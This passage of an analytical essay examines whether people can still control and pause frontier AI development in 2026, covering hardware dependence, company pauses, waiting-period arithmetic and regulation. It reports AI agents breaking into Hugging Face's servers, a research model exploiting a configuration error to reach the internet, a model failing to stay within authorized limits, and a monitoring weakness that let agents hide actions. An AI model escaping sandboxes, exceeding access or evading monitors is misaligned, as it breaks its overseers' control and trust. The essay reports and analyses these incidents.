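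LeCun also makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the table. He says that language models lack an internal model of the physical world to plan with, and that human-level intelligence will require a different design. He left Meta in late 2025 to build one. He may be right about human-level intelligence, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need it. They also made plans, however clumsily, and changed them when someone blocked a route.

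In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Its forecast about capability has failed badly, as the growth of METR's time horizon shows. Marcus made a better point about reliability, arguing that neural networks make unpredictable mistakes and should be combined with older kinds of software that follow explicit rules. Many of the most impressive systems now work this way. For example, Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is credible largely because Lean, a rule-following program, checked it.

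Later in 2022, Marcus offered to bet that AI would fail most of five tests in 2029. One test was to turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check, and another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI has come much closer to passing the mathematics test than most people expected, but the work that keeps data centers running is more like the cooking test.

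### Power without wide adoption

Surveys of ordinary firms could be misleading if AI's power is concentrated in a few places. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power between countries without spreading through any economy, so adoption figures would have missed their importance.

AI laboratories are one such place, because a company can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals to reorganize. Anthropic uses Claude for most of its merged code, but the Census Bureau's count includes it as one firm, like any other business that uses AI. Armies are another such place, since a single analyst using a chatbot brought the US close to boarding a Chinese ship.

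The third place is computer networks, where AI affects even organizations that refuse to use it. According to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), Microsoft's November security update fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Researchers have published more than 100,000 software flaws this year, over twice last year's total, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Technicians have to choose between installing a fix quickly, which can break the system, and testing it properly, which gives attackers more time.

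Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed a patch for the November 17 outage of the National Security Agency's classified network. The Observer's columnist is more careful and says he can't tell what caused any of the recent outages. Even so, staff at a hospital that has never bought an AI product may now spend their evenings installing patches because of AI. In Dahl's sense this is a real effect on what people do, but it doesn't transfer power to AI, because no system is steering the hospital toward anything.

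These examples make adoption figures weaker evidence of safety, but they don't show that a decisive shift has happened. The people who run a laboratory or an army still hold power over it unless they lose the ability to overrule their AI systems. Similarly, the steam engines and factories of the industrial revolution helped a few European countries dominate much of the world. That was decisive for the people those countries ruled, but the machines gained no power. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is entirely right, it is reassuring only about AI systems, not about the people who own them.

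### Who depends on whom

AI also needs things it can't yet provide for itself. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Data centers need electricity, cooling, buildings and people to replace what breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. More than three-quarters came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

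Software dealt with nearly all of them, and Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. So a data center may run for days with little human help. But software can't make a replacement chip or repair an electrical transformer. If everyone who supplies and maintains the hardware stopped work, AI systems would lose more of it every month until none was left.

That seems to put people firmly in charge, but people can also depend on AI. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that A's power over B is equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A provides, and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere. On this view, the side that would lose less if the relationship ended has more power.

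For most people and firms today, losing AI would be painful but bearable. A month without chatbots would do far less immediate harm than an hour without air traffic control. In April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company. Without it, developers who averaged 44 pull requests a month might go back to about 21, as in early 2025, a pace at which the company did business for years. The company would have more trouble with code that no second person had read and with competitors that kept their AI.

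It is harder to say what an AI system loses when people stop using it. A model that nobody runs can do nothing, but its file survives and will work just as well next year. The model loses something only if it has a goal that it needed to be running to achieve. It also can't benefit from people's dependence unless it can threaten to withhold its work, and for now its owner makes that threat. When a company can't do without Claude, Anthropic has the power under Emerson's formula, and can raise the price or end the contract.

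AI's dependence on people also protects them less than it seems to, because the people it depends on don't coordinate. A power company sells electricity to a data center without knowing what runs there, and a chipmaker has a commercial reason to keep selling. OpenAI's agents relied on OpenAI for all their computing, and OpenAI was still paying for it while they got into Hugging Face's servers. An AI system wouldn't need to control its suppliers as long as they profited from supplying it and saw no reason to stop.

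This dependence should last for years, since chip factories and power stations are slow to build and need many kinds of skilled work. It would weaken if robots learned to do that work. A robot that could cook in a stranger's kitchen would have much of the dexterity and judgment needed to repair a cooling system, so progress in robotics may be a better sign of how this dependence is changing than another AI record in mathematics.

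## Whether people can still slow or stop AI development

AI systems still run on chips and electricity that people supply, so people should be able to stop them. Whether they can do it in practice is the most direct test of who holds power. To slow AI development as a whole, three conditions have to hold:

1. People can technically stop a system, and they notice when they need to.
2. Someone with the authority to stop it is willing to.
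3. Enough rivals do the same.

Where the power lies depends on which condition fails. If a company tried to stop a system and couldn't, the system would have power over the company. If a chief executive could stop it but preferred not to, the executive would hold the power. If every chief executive wanted to slow down but was afraid to do so alone, nobody would control the pace of development, even though every system still obeyed its owner.

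### What the companies stopped in 2026

Semafor reports that in February, Anthropic dropped a promise to halt training once its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Its new safety policy allows more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

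In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

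During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI continued the series, though, and Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

Anthropic acted on November 30, when Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the September essay, Amodei had asked for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits that companies and governments in democracies would agree on, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He now announced three things that Anthropic was doing by itself:

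- It moved pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that no incident prompted this delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't far enough along by January.
- It is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, improve.
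- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

Anthropic is also using the time to reassign staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff are joining dozens who had already left capability research for alignment, security and safeguards.

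Whether six weeks is enough depends on how much time the work needs. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thought that an extra year or two now, about 9 to 17 times as long as six weeks, could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the lowest threshold, the main question would be whether the company can reliably monitor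 what the model is doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the two men as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then

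perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one model treats the word as a single piece, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, although the two predictions are equally good. A limit that applied to all companies would require them to calculate perplexity the same way. It might also miss gains from reinforcement learning, since an agent can get better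 at breaking into servers without getting better at predicting text.

Google, meanwhile, sped up, with four releases in October and November. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, attributed the faster pace to AI that helps develop AI. He said human oversight would remain essential but announced no delay.

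### How much a waiting period delays

Anthropic's 14 days are a small version of what Amodei wants from Congress, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend. Suppose a company takes *T* days to get from one model to the next, and then has to wait *w* days before the new model can help with the one after. If all capability research stopped during the wait, the company's pace would fall to

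T / (T + w)

of what it was.

| Days from one model to the next | Pace with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 60 | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The wait matters more as research gets faster, because a new model can't help improve AI until the wait is over, however good AI becomes at that work. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow a chain reaction.

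These figures are upper limits on the effect, because people and older models keep working during the wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), assumes in Amodei's favor that this work stops. He also supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that model by 84 days, which he considers absurdly little. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

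The AI Futures Project's model accounts for work done during the wait and produces estimates of shorter delays. Lifland (2026) reports the model's median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
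| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland also estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its other research continues, whereas a waiting period would apply to successive models.

These numbers are very uncertain, and they come from people who expect AI to take over AI research soon. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that every small improvement triggers a new wait, but a company that decides for itself which models "advance the frontier" could wait much less often. The comparison between the measures is more convincing than the exact figures, because a rule that applies repeatedly should slow a feedback loop more than a single postponement.

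### Why a company may not slow down alone

Anthropic hasn't adopted the 60-to-90-day wait on its own. A table shows why a company might want a law that makes every company wait, yet not wait without one. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. The invented scores show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profits and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
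|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Here each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. By racing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both companies race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

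Now suppose that both companies are frightened enough of the technology to prefer slowing together to winning. Only the 3s and 4s change places.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In this assurance game, A wants to slow down if B does and to race if B does. If *q* is the probability that B slows, A's expected payoff is 4*q* from slowing and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing is better whenever *q* is above one-half. Two companies that trust each other can therefore slow down without any law. This gets harder with more companies. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing, and A does better by slowing only if all four slow. The chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which is below one-half, so A would race even though it thinks each rival will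 probably slow.

The remedies differ too. In an assurance game, letting companies check on each other may be enough, which is one purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that can see its rival slowing down still gains by racing, so racing has to carry a penalty. A fine worth 2 points would make slowing the better choice whatever the other company did.

The companies mostly talk as if they were in an assurance game. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for common standards, because it too does better when everyone slows than when everyone races. Google's releases don't show which game the companies are in either, since a company that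 expects its rivals to race will race in both.

What companies do voluntarily in response to each other is better evidence. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, OpenAI made the same promise, as one would expect in an assurance game. But thezvi finds that neither company has fully provided that access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. In June, Anthropic itself described something close to a prisoner's dilemma, warning that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues could take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

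The evidence so far suggests that small, visible promises are an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Long slowdowns that rivals can't check look closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the others do. Governments don't have to know which game they face, because a penalty large enough to stop racing in a prisoner's dilemma also works in an assurance game.

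Slowing down alone gets the worst score in both tables, so neither explains why OpenAI and Anthropic paused while others carried on. The tables describe slowdowns long enough for a company to lose its position. The two companies probably paused because a short pause has benefits of its own. OpenAI could hardly continue training models that kept reaching the internet, and Anthropic wants to protect its next model from thieves.

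Häggström thinks a company should stop even then, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have also defended stopping alone to raise awareness, arguing against the writer Scott Alexander. Anthropic answered in June that a lone pause would change who leads without starting the wider debate that is needed. That is a fair point if the danger would be the same whoever leads. But if Anthropic's own models are a large part of the danger, stopping alone would do some good by removing that part.

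### What governments can enforce

Amodei wants a US law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would limit how fast AI can improve AI, and he suggests using the waiting period to do this. It would also let the government hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland supports most of this but would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which he thinks would slow them more reliably than judging whether each model is safe.

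The powers that governments already have are much weaker. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. A company that wants European customers can't ignore these powers. But they mainly concern models offered in Europe, so they would be hard to use against a training run in the United States if the company kept the resulting model to itself.

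In the United States, the states have acted first, and several now require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. These reporting requirements don't give anyone the power to stop a training run. Anthropic supported the laws, but Amodei argued in June that transparency was no longer enough. thezvi is skeptical of reports in general. He writes that Anthropic has one framework for complying with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy, and he expects that a company with worse intentions could easily game such requirements.

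Congress could take even this away by overriding state law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, encourages outside evaluation but is voluntary. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. The government would need a separate law to punish a company that broke the accord.

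The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit which AI systems either country trains.

Amodei and his critics disagree most about China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the US slows down somewhat. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research now to show China that the US is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. thezvi points out that fear of China is not a reason to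 oppose a pause that China joins, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support one.

An agreement between countries to limit AI development depends on being able to check that each country complies. As Anthropic says, a small training run is easy to hide. But the largest runs need huge data centers and chips that only a few factories can make, so governments could count chips and monitor power use. That would catch a country building a much larger model than it had agreed to, but not one that had secretly found a better method.

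### Objections to slowing down

Some people think that even modest delays do harm. Their best argument comes from Amodei, who writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI will cure diseases, people will die during any delay who could have been saved. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year. If a six-week pause delayed that by six weeks, about 115,000 more people would die. If Lifland is right that the pause would delay progress by only two or three days, the number is about 7,000. A pause that hardly delays progress may do little for safety, but it can't also cause a huge number of deaths by delaying cures. Anyone who wants a much longer slowdown has to accept the larger number and argue that avoiding a catastrophe justifies it.

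Others doubt Amodei's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that his proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused the company of such "regulatory capture" in 2025. Critics gained another argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

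Amodei's proposals could both help and hurt Anthropic. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect Anthropic from newcomers. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model to put to use, which has often been Anthropic. Amodei may well want both safety and an advantage, and his proposals could be good for the public even if he profits from them.

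### Whether the pauses were cheap

When OpenAI and Anthropic ordered training to stop this year, it stopped, and no AI system is known to have prevented it. But both companies chose when to stop and for how long, so the pauses are evidence only that they can stop the kind of work they were willing to interrupt.

How much Anthropic gave up is in dispute. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it at six weeks, or about 3% if the true delay is two or three days. According to UA.News, Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research continues and makes up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer without knowing how much of Anthropic's progress comes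 from large pretraining runs.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, after falling below their initial price the week before. Shares rise for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it weakens the case that companies can't afford to be cautious.

OpenAI's September pause had more obvious causes and came at what the company calls a "real competitive cost". It also shows a limit on the technical ability to stop, because OpenAI has to know when stopping is necessary. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, and the company alone decided that it was safe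 to continue.

Nobody can recall the AI models that companies have already released for public download. Companies still control the most capable models, which they keep on their own computers, but if a thief copied one, it could become impossible to recall too. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to guard against such theft.

People who can stop an AI system could also come to believe that they shouldn't, and their ability to stop it would then no longer matter much. Lotz notes an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei, however, has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

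Stopping would be much stronger evidence of control if a company lost its lead by doing so, or if customers depended on the system. Anthropic may face the first situation in January. It has promised to wait longer if its safety work is behind schedule by then. During that time, Google might release another model, and new shareholders might ask what the delay is costing them.
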